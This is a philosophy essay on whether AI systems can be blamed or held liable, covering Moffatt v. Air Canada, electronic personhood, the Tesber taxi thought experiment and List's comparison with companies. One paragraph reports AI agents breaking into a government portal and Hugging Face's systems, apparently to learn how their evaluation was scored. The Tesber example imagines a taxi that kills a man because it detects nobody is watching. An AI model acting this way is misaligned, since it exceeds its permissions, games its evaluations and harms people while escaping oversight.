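Suppose a restaurant gives forty people food poisoning. The owner had refused to repair the fridge, and the cook had left the chicken out all afternoon. The owner wants everyone to blame the cook. If they do, other owners might conclude that they needn't repair their fridges either. That danger is a reason to be careful about how we talk about the cook, but it isn't evidence that she is innocent.

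If a company could use "the taxi is to blame" as an excuse, we have a reason not to say it too readily, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is false.

Some opponents would reject this distinction. Johnson and Miller treat the dispute as a struggle over how to understand computer systems, not an attempt to discover what they truly are. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defines a moral agent as something a society deems responsible for its actions. She thinks people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities, but sees no good reason to do so. On a view like hers, whether machines become moral agents is largely a decision, so the consequences of making them moral agents are relevant.

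That is plausible for some kinds of status. Whether sixteen-year-olds are voters depends on the law, and a legislature should consider the consequences before changing it. But a society can be wrong to hold something responsible. If the court that hanged the pig at Falaise deemed it responsible, and the people of Falaise agreed, then the pig was a moral agent on Bryson's definition. Most of us would rather say that they had made a mistake. A society could presumably also make the opposite mistake, by not blaming a machine that was responsible.

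The practical argument also assumes that people will be less to blame if the machine is to blame too. But blaming one party doesn't clear another, as with the pilots over Dresden, and the restaurant owner should have repaired the fridge whatever the cook did. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, argue similarly that a designer would keep a strong moral responsibility for a program even if it could rewrite its own rules and met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Keith Miller co-wrote both papers, so at least one critic of artificial moral agents thinks people would stay responsible even if the critics were wrong.

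Money is different, because the customers should be compensated only once. But many legal systems allow a victim to recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then settle their shares among themselves. So adding another culprit needn't reduce what the victim receives, even if that culprit has no money.

People may still let the owner off once they are angry with the cook. Logic can't rule this out, and whether it happens is a question for experiments on shifting blame.

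In other cases, one agent's choice does excuse another. A shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't normally to blame if the customer stabs somebody with it, partly because the customer is a responsible adult who chose to do so. A manufacturer might claim that it is in the same position as the shop, and that if its taxi is a responsible agent, the manufacturer isn't to blame for what the taxi chooses to do.

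But the shop didn't shape the customer's character, and it would be to blame if he had told the shop what he planned to do. A company that builds a taxi, tests it and sends it out at night is more like a company that hires and trains a security guard. If the guard beats up a shoplifter, we blame the guard, but we also ask what his employer taught him and whether anyone had complained about him before, and those questions would be just as relevant for a guard dog.

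### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. He bought a ticket, then learned from staff that the airline didn't allow this.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers records that Air Canada denied liability for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

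In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the words about a separate legal entity are Rivers's own summary of the airline's argument. He also complained, in a passage quoted by Sookman (2024), that the airline had not explained why it thought it wasn't liable. The case is therefore not clearly one of a company blaming its chatbot. Perhaps nobody at Air Canada had any view about whether a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions.

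Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. *It was my chatbot not me*, a note by the law firm Lerners, explains why he found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The airline had to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

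Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. If a woman at the check-in desk had given Moffatt the same advice, she might have deserved some blame for not checking it, but an employer is normally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. So even if the chatbot was responsible for its own words, one could still conclude that the airline should pay. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it decided nothing about moral responsibility.

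California has since barred a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The maker of Matthias's lift, for example, could still argue that it could not have predicted what the lift would learn.

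AB 316 stops a company from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, without settling whether the system itself can be to blame. This counts against the practical argument because it shows that a legislature can remove much of the danger without denying that machines are responsible. But the law only governs what companies say in court. Wasserziehr also worries about what they say elsewhere, and a statute of this kind will not stop an executive from blaming the software at a press conference.

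### Electronic persons

A company would have a better excuse if the law let the machine pay for the damage itself. The machine would then need legal personhood, which means having legal rights or duties in its own name, as companies do. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm done by robots, including, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated ones the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

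The resolution was not a law, and it was more cautious than some of the reporting suggested. An earlier draft had said that a robot's autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, but the adopted text presented this only as a question.

Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, published a reply the same year. They agreed that the law could make a robot a legal person. They see legal personhood as a useful fiction, and a legislature can grant some of its rights and duties without others. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, mainly to ensure that nobody owns it.

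They objected that a right or duty is worth little without a way to enforce it. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and because nature can't sue for itself, it also allows anyone in the country to sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 some Ecuadorians used this rule to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Somebody who wanted to sue a robot would similarly need someone to answer the claim on the robot's behalf, and some money to pay it.

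The International Tin Council shows what can happen when the members of a legal person aren't liable for its debts. A group of states set up the Council as a legal person and used it to try to corner the world market in tin. It ran up large debts, the price of tin collapsed, and it couldn't pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords ruled against the creditors because their contracts were with the Council, not the states.

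Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared that people would use robots in the same way, giving the riskiest work to an electronic person with no money. Courts can make a legal person's owners pay, but they rarely do. Doing so would be even harder if a robot had been operating for years without anyone directing it. Solum had noted that nobody can jail a program, so if the robot couldn't pay, a court would have few other ways to penalize it.

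This is a good argument against creating electronic persons carelessly, but it may not rule them out altogether, since the law could require insurance or make the owner guarantee the robot's debts. Christian List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) mentions a liability-transfer arrangement as one possible condition for allowing autonomous systems to do high-stakes work. Bryson and her co-authors concede that very careful planning might make robots accountable, but they think the gains would be too small to justify the risk.

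Legal personhood is a poor guide to moral responsibility. The Tin Council could owe money without understanding that debtors ought to pay. A machine might also be ruthless, in Altehenger and colleagues' sense, even in a country whose law treats it as equipment.

The European proposal never became law. In October 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have helped victims sue the people and companies responsible, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on defective products remains. It treats software as a product and will cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

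Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also excludes animals and features of the environment, and Utah's adds plants, the weather and astronomical objects. These laws prevent anyone from shifting responsibility to an AI as a legal person, but unlike AB 316, they don't deal with the defence that a machine acted on its own.

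A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying. A legislature can decide who pays for a crash and who may marry, but its vote can't determine whether a machine feels anything.

### When nobody can find the person

All this assumes there is a company or person to sue. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers crimes in which there may be no obvious defendant. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, could hire people online to do small jobs that together add up to a crime. The workers might not know what they were taking part in, and the user might be anonymous or have asked for something legal.

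Krook compares this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested with a crossbow after setting out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he described his plan, it called it wise. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. In another case, the court said that replying "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill your wife could be enough.

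According to Krook, the judge neither decided whether the chatbot was culpable nor focused on the liability of the company that made it. So the company did not need to blame its chatbot to keep the focus off its own liability. Denying that the chatbot was responsible would not have brought the company into court.

Krook rejects holding AI agents themselves responsible, which he finds unsatisfying in practice. He would rather make developers liable for harm to the public, and users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks. This keeps the blame on human beings, but not necessarily on the most powerful ones. A courier who earns a few dollars for delivering a parcel has much less control over the plan than the company that built the agent.

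Something similar happened after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which was testing the car, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Wasserziehr's argument is about companies that escape blame by blaming a machine, but a company can also escape it because the law blames a lower-level worker.

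In 2026, machines appeared to act for reasons of their own. Agents belonging to OpenAI entered an Australian government portal and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in the attack on Hugging Face. It thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. One might describe the motives of students who broke into a school office before an exam in similar terms.

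But describing the agents' motives did not excuse OpenAI. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the company over the breach. OpenAI contained the agents, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Like taking a taxi off the road, these measures burdened the company. The case suggests that people can talk about what machines were trying to do and still demand answers from those who ran them. The case is fairly easy, though, because everyone knew whose agents they were.

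Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that looking for a human scapegoat is too simple when many people have contributed parts to a system and none of them directly determines what it does. His principle is that anyone who accepts something they were free to refuse is responsible for accepting it. On this principle, an agent that acts on a language model's foolish recommendation is responsible for doing so. Burgess thinks responsibility can easily extend to AI agents when tracing it further becomes impractical, and he imagines the law treating them first as artefacts, then as minors, and finally as responsible individuals.

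He doesn't intend this as an excuse for people. He says an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it, and that negligent policies could shift the balance of blame. But how hard it is to trace a decision depends partly on what people chose to build. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that if companies release agents for which no human can fairly be responsible, it will be because people decided to trust the learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility to humans. If responsibility passed to the machine whenever a decision couldn't be traced, a company could reduce its share by keeping worse records.

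## The view that AI systems can be blameworthy in a limited sense

If a machine and its makers can both be to blame, blaming the machine need not excuse anyone. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines do deserve blame, though only in the attributability sense, in which an act shows something morally bad about the agent. Their main example is the profit-seeking taxi in the dark lane. They limit their claim to "realistic" AI systems, meaning those that already exist or very probably will soon, and set aside science-fiction robots like C-3PO.

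### Travis and Tesber

The argument starts with a human taxi driver, Travis, whose main goal at work is to make as much money as possible. He has learned that obeying the traffic rules usually helps, but that breaking them can earn him more when nobody is watching. One night, on a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take too long. It is dark, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will ever find out, so he runs the man over.

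Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has the same goal as Travis and has learned the same lesson about traffic rules. Because it monitors its passengers and surroundings, it detects that nobody is watching. It draws the same conclusion as Travis and drives on.

Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think he is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations and acts accordingly. Tesber seems just as indifferent. One could deny that Travis is blameworthy, perhaps on the grounds that he must be a psychopath, but many prominent philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

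The obvious difference is that Travis literally doesn't care about the man, whereas a car may "not care" only as a figure of speech. A parking meter doesn't care about anyone either, and we don't call it ruthless. To answer this objection, we need an account of caring precise enough to test on a machine.

### Wanting the wrong things, or not wanting the right ones

Altehenger and colleagues take their account from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which holds that you care about something if and only if you desire it intrinsically. To desire something intrinsically is to want it for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.

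The principle they draw from the book, slightly simplified, is that an agent is blameworthy for an act if one of these facts explains it:

- (a) the agent has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad; or
- (b) the agent lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

An agent can want all of what is right or good, or only part of it. If utilitarianism were true, and we ought always to produce the most happiness, wanting all of it would mean wanting to maximise happiness. Wanting part of it might mean wanting to relieve suffering, tell the truth, share things equally or avoid killing people. The agent must also want these things under the right description. A robot that wanted only to obey its rule book would not count as wanting to relieve suffering, even if the rules required it to hand out painkillers.

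The explanation also has to make sense of the act in terms of what the agent wants. Arpaly and Schroeder assume, roughly, that an act makes sense if it does the most to satisfy the agent's intrinsic desires. If stopping would cost Tesber £20 and money is all it wants, driving on is better by £20. If Tesber also wanted to avoid killing people as strongly as it wanted £1 million, stopping would be better by £999,980. But if it wanted to avoid killing only as strongly as it wanted £5, it would still have driven on and killed the man, so what matters is that Tesber has no *strong enough* desire to avoid killing.

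Tesber is blameworthy under (b), because it doesn't want to hurt the man but has no desire that would stop it from hurting him. A combat drone that wanted only to kill people would be blameworthy under (a).

The principle is controversial, and Altehenger, Menges and Schulte say they cannot fully defend it. David Shoemaker thinks that caring about something means being disposed to have certain emotions. Angela Smith and others think that the quality of someone's will depends on their judgements about what there is reason to do. Altehenger and colleagues prefer the account based on desire because they don't want to claim that machines have emotions or make such judgements. Anyone who thinks that caring requires feelings will therefore find little reason in their argument to blame Tesber.

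### Whether a taxi can want anything

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues test Tesber against four theories.

Functionalists hold that a desire is a disposition to act, or the state that underlies that disposition. On a simple version, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this disposition doesn't depend on a more basic one. So if its representations count as beliefs, Tesber has an intrinsic desire for money.

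Teleofunctionalists define a desire as a state whose function is to cause certain kinds of behaviour. It can have that function without fulfilling it, just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to do so. In animals, these functions come from evolution or learning. Tesber did not evolve, but Altehenger and colleagues think that learning or its designers' intentions could give its internal states functions. If neither could, they argue, even an android that behaved and processed information exactly as we do would have no desires, which they find unacceptable.

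This theory's implications are less clear when training goes wrong, as with the warehouse robot that learned to carry parcels to green doors. The robot wants to reach the loading bay if its designers' intentions determine the function of its states, but it wants to reach green doors if its learning determines that function.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory of desire. On this theory, Louis wants his dance partner to smile because his learning system treats her smiles as a reward. Likewise, if Tesber learns by reinforcement, and representing a profit strengthens the processes that led to it, then Tesber wants profit.

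But suppose the taxi company had trained Tesber in a laboratory and installed only the finished software, without the learning mechanism. Tesber would have driven over the man in exactly the same way, but on the reward theory it would have wanted nothing, so no desire could have made sense of what it did. This case is awkward for anyone who accepts both the principle and the reward theory, because it would be odd if Tesber's ruthlessness depended on whether it could still learn. Functionalism avoids this problem, since the finished software still disposes Tesber to pursue profit.

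On the phenomenological theory, to want something is to be disposed to have certain feelings about it, such as pleasure when you come to believe you have it. Tesber presumably feels nothing, so it seems to want nothing. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that machines could have feelings. This is true, but it gives us no reason to think Tesber does want money. Someone who accepts this theory could reasonably wait for evidence of feeling before calling Tesber ruthless.

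Altehenger, Menges and Schulte conclude that there are strong reasons to accept, or at least take seriously, the idea that machines like Tesber can have intrinsic desires. They mention John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument but do not discuss it in detail. Searle imagined a man who cannot read Chinese but gives sensible answers to Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. If Searle was right that running a program is never enough for understanding, then Tesber's program does not by itself give it a desire for money or a belief that there is a man in the road. Altehenger and colleagues call arguments of this kind highly controversial and ultimately unconvincing.

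### Aliens, rain and dogs

Part (b) of the principle needs restricting, because it is easy to lack a desire. A falling tree has no desire to avoid killing people, but the lack of that desire does not explain why it kills someone.

Arpaly and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a harvest that failed because it didn't rain. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but it would be silly to say that they failed because the aliens didn't do this. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that an absence explains something only if the missing thing makes a difference in "nearby possible worlds", which are ways things could have been that closely resemble the way they are. There are nearby worlds in which it rains and the crops survive, but none in which aliens bring eternal life.

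Applied to Tesber, this means that its lack of a desire to avoid killing people explains what it did only if:

1. there are nearby possible worlds in which Tesber has that desire; and
2. in those worlds, Tesber does not run the man over.

Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber meets both conditions. Its designers could easily have given it the desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned that desire in a different environment. With the desire, it would have stopped. The tree fails condition 1. The other taxi fails condition 2 because it mistook the woman on the crossing for a shadow, so the desire would not have helped it avoid her. The principle therefore correctly distinguishes ruthlessness from error.

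The conditions are also supposed to exempt dogs and toddlers. A dog wants things and presumably has no intrinsic desire to do what is right, but Altehenger and colleagues argue that its biology keeps it from being blameworthy under (b). There is no nearby world in which a dog or a toddler acquires a desire as sophisticated as an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain what either of them does.

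This is plausible for killing but less so for simpler kinds of harm. Suppose a two-year-old hits her brother with a wooden train because she wants his biscuit. Toddlers sometimes seem to mind when another child is hurt, and she might easily have minded hurting him. If she had minded enough, she wouldn't have hit him. So her lack of a good desire does seem to explain why she hit him, and the principle then implies that she is blameworthy.

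The exemption may also cover too many adults. Suppose Travis was born with a brain abnormality that makes him unable to care whether other people live or die. Then there is no nearby world in which he wants to avoid killing, just as there is none in which a dog does. He would escape blame under (b) because his indifference was incurable. That is hard to accept, especially for anyone who thinks psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense.

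Another odd result is that whether an animal is blameworthy could depend on which products are for sale. Suppose a cheap pill gives dogs an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and the day after it goes on sale, a dog that has never taken it kills a postman. The dog could easily have had the desire, because its owner could have bought the pill, so it no longer seems to be exempt. But the dog is the same as it was before the pill went on sale. Tesber's case is similar, because it could easily have had a better desire mainly in the sense that its engineers could have given it one. That seems at least as much a reason to blame the engineers as to blame Tesber.

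Altehenger and colleagues' second reply is that even if the principle does imply that some animals and small children are blameworthy, this isn't a decisive objection, because blameworthiness in the attributability sense doesn't justify punishment. But this reply works only if there is more than one kind of responsibility. They concede that the principle seems to have implausible implications if anyone blameworthy in the attributability sense is blameworthy in every sense. The reply also makes their conclusion less striking, because it is much less surprising that Tesber is like Travis if the dog is like Travis too.

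### Chess programs and thermostats

We can apply Altehenger and colleagues' principle to thermostats and chess programs, which they don't discuss. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a certain point. It doesn't learn, and it doesn't work out which of several actions would warm the room, so on most versions of these theories it has no desires. Even if we said that it wanted the room to be warm, engineers couldn't easily make it want to keep people alive, because they would have to build a much more complicated device.

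A chess program that searches for winning moves is a harder case, since a functionalist might well say it wants to win. Normally it does nothing wrong, so there is nothing to blame it for. But suppose it has a camera and controls a robot arm. A boy reaches across the board, and the program detects his hand and calculates that waiting would use two seconds of its clock time. The arm keeps moving and breaks his finger. The programmers could easily have made the program give more weight to avoiding hands than to saving time.

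This program seems to be blameworthy for the same reason as Tesber. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say what Tesber has that the chess program lacks. The difference can't be consciousness, since the argument does not rely on Tesber being conscious. We might require a blameworthy machine to recognise that the boy is someone who can be hurt, not just an obstacle. But then we would have to ask whether Tesber recognises this about the man in the lane, and the argument was supposed to work without showing that Tesber understands why killing is wrong.

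Altehenger and colleagues consider the objection that their conclusion is too counterintuitive to be true. They reply that, if so, either an interesting theory of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. That is fair, but it only shows that the argument is interesting, not that Tesber is blameworthy. They also reply that the conclusion is less strange than it sounds, because it implies only that we can fittingly judge Tesber to be morally bad in some way and disapprove of what it did.

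### Disapproval without resentment

Altehenger and colleagues defend a kind of blame that consists of a negative moral judgement, such as that Tesber is ruthless, and disapproval of its conduct. This blame doesn't involve resentment or indignation, which many philosophers consider essential to some kinds of blame. The dead man's family would be furious with Travis, but Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that fury would be a fitting response to Tesber.

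Some will doubt that blame in this limited sense is really blame. Altehenger and colleagues reply that we often use the word this way, and they adapt an example from Miranda Fricker. Two people discuss a coming strike in France. One thinks it is the lorry drivers' fault for being greedy, and the other thinks it is the management's fault for being stingy. Both are blaming somebody, though neither need be angry.

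But we can also make a negative moral judgement about something and disapprove of it without blaming it. For example, we might call a law cruel and disapprove of it, but blame the people who passed it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte could reply that the law has no desires, so calling it cruel is really a comment on those people or on its effects. Calling Tesber ruthless need not be a comment on its engineers, who might have been kind people who would be horrified by what it did. If Tesber really does have desires, this seems a good reply, and it matters much less whether we call our response to its ruthlessness "blame".

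According to Altehenger and colleagues, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King went further in 2023, arguing that decision-making algorithms can show too little concern for certain groups and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses.

Blaming a machine might be useful even if the machine were not blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues compare blaming something that isn't blameworthy to being amused by a joke that isn't funny. There may be reasons to do it, but the response does not fit its object.

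Even if blaming Tesber is fitting, Altehenger and colleagues' argument does not justify punishing it or otherwise treating it badly. The taxi company might scrap Tesber because it is dangerous, but could not say that Tesber deserved this for being ruthless. They add that we still need strong incentives to make AI systems safe, and ways to compensate people whom these systems harm.

### Machines that can answer for themselves

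In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) discusses whether we could ask machines to answer for what they do. Altehenger and colleagues cite him as arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, but his claim in this paper is weaker. Tigard says that true answerability is tied to distinctly human capacities. He also finds it intuitively implausible that a machine's behaviour could express its underlying character, as Tesber's behaviour is supposed to.

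Tigard's main worry, which he takes from John Danaher, is that automation weakens the connection between what people do and what happens to them. People need this connection to live meaningful lives, and they may lose some of it when the machines around them behave in ways they can't understand. Tigard's solution is "technological answerability", a machine's capacity to recognise when people are demanding an answer and to respond accordingly.

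Tigard points out that an AI system's answer can satisfy people without a full technical explanation. For example, an elderly woman notices that her lights have dimmed and asks her robotic assistant why. It tells her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. A music app might say that it recommended a song because the listener liked similar ones, or because the record label had paid it to. Between people, even an excuse or an apology may be enough. A man whose friend asks why he chews with his mouth open might just say that he is sorry and has a cold.

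The assistant's answer sounds like a justification, since it gives a reason for dimming the lights, but it does not show that the machine had reasons of its own, as Smith's account requires. The manufacturer may have chosen that reason in advance, and a machine could also give the woman a comforting answer that had nothing to do with why the lights dimmed. Tigard recognises the risk of deception and suggests that people should be able to tell a machine's answers from a human's.

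Tigard argues only that we may have reason to build the capacity to answer into some machines, not that we should hold them responsible in this way. He adds that there are often good reasons not to release people from responsibility. If Tesber had this capacity, it could tell investigators that it had driven over the man to save time. This would help them find out what had gone wrong, but it would not make Tesber answerable in the full sense or justify punishing it.

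### Accountable without being responsible

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without having free will, having mental states, or being responsible for anything. They call this "mind-less morality".

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders imagine two agents, H and W, who look after a hospital patient. Both monitor her health, make flexible decisions about the temperature of her room, and revise their methods based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but Floridi and Sanders don't say which. They argue that anyone who can't tell the two apart should accept that both are moral agents.

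The description leaves out whether H meant to kill her. Floridi and Sanders think this matters to whether H is responsible, but not to whether H did something bad. They suggest that people could set a threshold for an agent's behaviour and call the agent good as long as it stayed within it. An email filter, for example, might be good if it missorted no more than a certain percentage of messages. An ordinary thermostat would not be an agent, but a hospital thermostat that could change its own criteria might be, and it would be good if it kept the patients well enough.

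When Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call an artificial agent "accountable" in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", they mean only that it is the source of a good or bad action. To be responsible, it would also have to be a fitting target of praise or blame. They say Oedipus was accountable, but not responsible, for killing his father and marrying his mother, which he had tried hard to avoid.

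Most other writers use "accountable" differently from Floridi and Sanders. For Watson, accountability concerns whether others may sanction an agent for what it did. Kenneth Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* counts something as a moral agent only if people can properly hold it accountable, and argues that it seems irrational to praise or censure anything that is not conscious. Véliz argues that algorithms lack sentience and so are not accountable. She disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about whether an algorithm can be a moral agent, but they use "accountable" in a different sense, so her claim that algorithms are not accountable does not necessarily contradict their claim that algorithms can be.

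Even in this limited sense, moral agency may depend too much on which details an observer ignores. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, the reply by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, considers a program controlled by a table that it cannot modify. A user who doesn't see the table might take the program for a moral agent, but its designer can see how it differs from a human. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

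The taxi that misclassified the woman as a shadow could be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, if it could adapt, because it was the source of her injury. But they agree that blaming such a machine would be ridiculous. On their view, re-engineering it would not be a punishment, just as building higher banks to stop a flood does not punish the river.

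## The view that AI systems can be responsible as companies are

People blame companies as well as human beings, even though companies cannot feel anything. If this blame is justified, something can be responsible without being much like a person. Christian List uses this idea to argue that AI systems could be responsible too. He means more by "responsible" than Altehenger and colleagues do, because he thinks courts may punish a responsible company, not just that people may disapprove of it.

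### Blaming the company and not just its staff

In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry was careless about safety at every level. Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) borrows the case from Philip Pettit and asks whether the company itself could have been to blame.

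The shortfall in blame doesn't prove that the ferry company itself was to blame. List accepts that the blame individuals deserve may sometimes add up to less than seems right for a disaster, and that looking for a guilty company to make up the difference could be wishful thinking. If a crowd surges in a town centre through a freak combination of events and people get hurt, nobody is to blame, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. To show that the ferry company was different from the crowd, one has to show that it was an agent.

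A company, unlike a crowd, has a way of making decisions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises the classic account of this by the philosopher Peter French. On his account, a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and decision-making rules, which turns what individual people intend and do into a decision of the company.

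List uses the example of a court to show that a company's decision can't always be just whatever most of its decision-makers think. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did what he is accused of, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
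| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge is consistent, because each thinks one condition fails and the defendant is therefore not liable. But a court that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself, holding both that the defendant met all three conditions for liability and that he was not liable.

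The court therefore needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority. If it votes only on the three conditions and works out the verdict from the results, the defendant loses although no judge thinks he should. If it votes only on the verdict, he wins, but two of the three judges would reject any reason the court gave. List notes that no group can always follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and still hold consistent views.

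A company's board can get into the same position. Suppose the three directors of a taxi company agree to run their driverless cars at night only if the cameras work well enough in the dark, enough people want rides, and the insurer approves. Each director thinks a different condition fails, so all three oppose running the cars. But two of the three think each condition is met, and the company's rules settle each condition by majority vote, so the cars go out. If one of them hits a woman on a crossing, every director can truthfully say he was against running the cars that night.

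No director holds the company's view that the cars should go out. This is a problem for the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talk of a group's beliefs is only an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. List also points out that economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals. He thinks that if our best explanations require such agents, we have some reason to believe they are real.

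It is less clear that the example leaves the company any blame beyond the directors' share. The directors could see what their votes would lead to, and they could have changed the rules. List agrees that members may be responsible for carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing the organisation. He also considers a way to blame people whose votes made no difference. If five directors vote unanimously for something that needs three votes, no single vote changes the result, but each is a necessary part of some set of three that would have been enough. But he denies that the members' responsibility must always add up to the company's.

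### From companies to machines

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List extends the argument to AI. The philosopher Michael Da Silva set it out, and criticised it, the following year in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some companies and some AI systems are intentional agents, although neither are human beings.
2. An intentional agent is fit to bear responsibility if it meets certain further conditions.
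3. Companies can meet those conditions.
4. Nothing in the conditions restricts them to human beings or to groups of human beings.
5. Therefore, an AI system that met them would be fit to bear responsibility too.

List gives three conditions in *Group Responsibility*:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and those judgements can guide what it does.
- **Relevant information:** it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
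- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

A company could meet the first condition by having a committee that assesses every new route for safety and can veto it. The company can usually find out at least as much about the effects of its actions as any one person can. Free choice is harder to establish, but List cites Kendy Hess's argument that companies act through their own mechanisms for responding to reasons, rather than as puppets.

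An AI system could probably meet the information condition, since a driverless taxi may have more data about the road than a human driver. List has also argued that such systems could have free will. Moral agency is the hardest condition for them, and he claims only that no conceptual barrier prevents a future machine from meeting it.

List's conclusion is therefore conditional, and many opponents of machine responsibility could accept it. The comparison is more useful against objections that would also excuse companies, such as the objection that Sparrow's bomber cannot suffer, since companies cannot suffer either. List denies that companies are conscious, and therefore that they matter morally in themselves, but he still thinks they can be to blame. If he is right, a company is a moral agent without being a moral patient, and a machine could be too.

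Hakli and Mäkelä also compare robots with groups, but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think a robot's history deprives it of autonomy. Yet founders design companies too, usually to make money, and few people think this excuses a company that lets its ferry sink. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the people in a company can change its purpose. But then the company is responsible because of something it gets from its members, and the comparison with machines looks weaker.

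### A licence for dangerous machines

List thinks powerful companies should have to show that they are fit to bear responsibility before they receive a licence. Under this proposal, if the ferry company wasn't fit, it shouldn't have received a licence to run ferries. List suggests a similar rule for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own. Altehenger and Menges quote him as saying that such systems may be the first artefacts in history to be genuine decision-makers.

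Under this rule, regulators would permit an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting only if it was a moral agent or somebody had agreed to take on liability for what it did. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, but List has in mind many military, medical and financial uses. If driverless taxis counted, a taxi that could not judge that running people over was wrong could still operate if its manufacturer or operator had accepted liability. A regulator could therefore apply the rule without ever treating a machine as responsible.

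A responsible agent would also need some way to pay. Courts can fine a company or restrict what it does, and List holds that companies that are moral agents must be able to hold funds to compensate people they harm. Da Silva doubts that this can work for machines. Unless the law makes a self-driving taxi a legal person, its compensation fund will most likely belong to the company that developed it, so the company would be the one paying. This makes it hard to hold the taxi liable, but not to blame it, since we can blame a thief who has no money to repay the victim.

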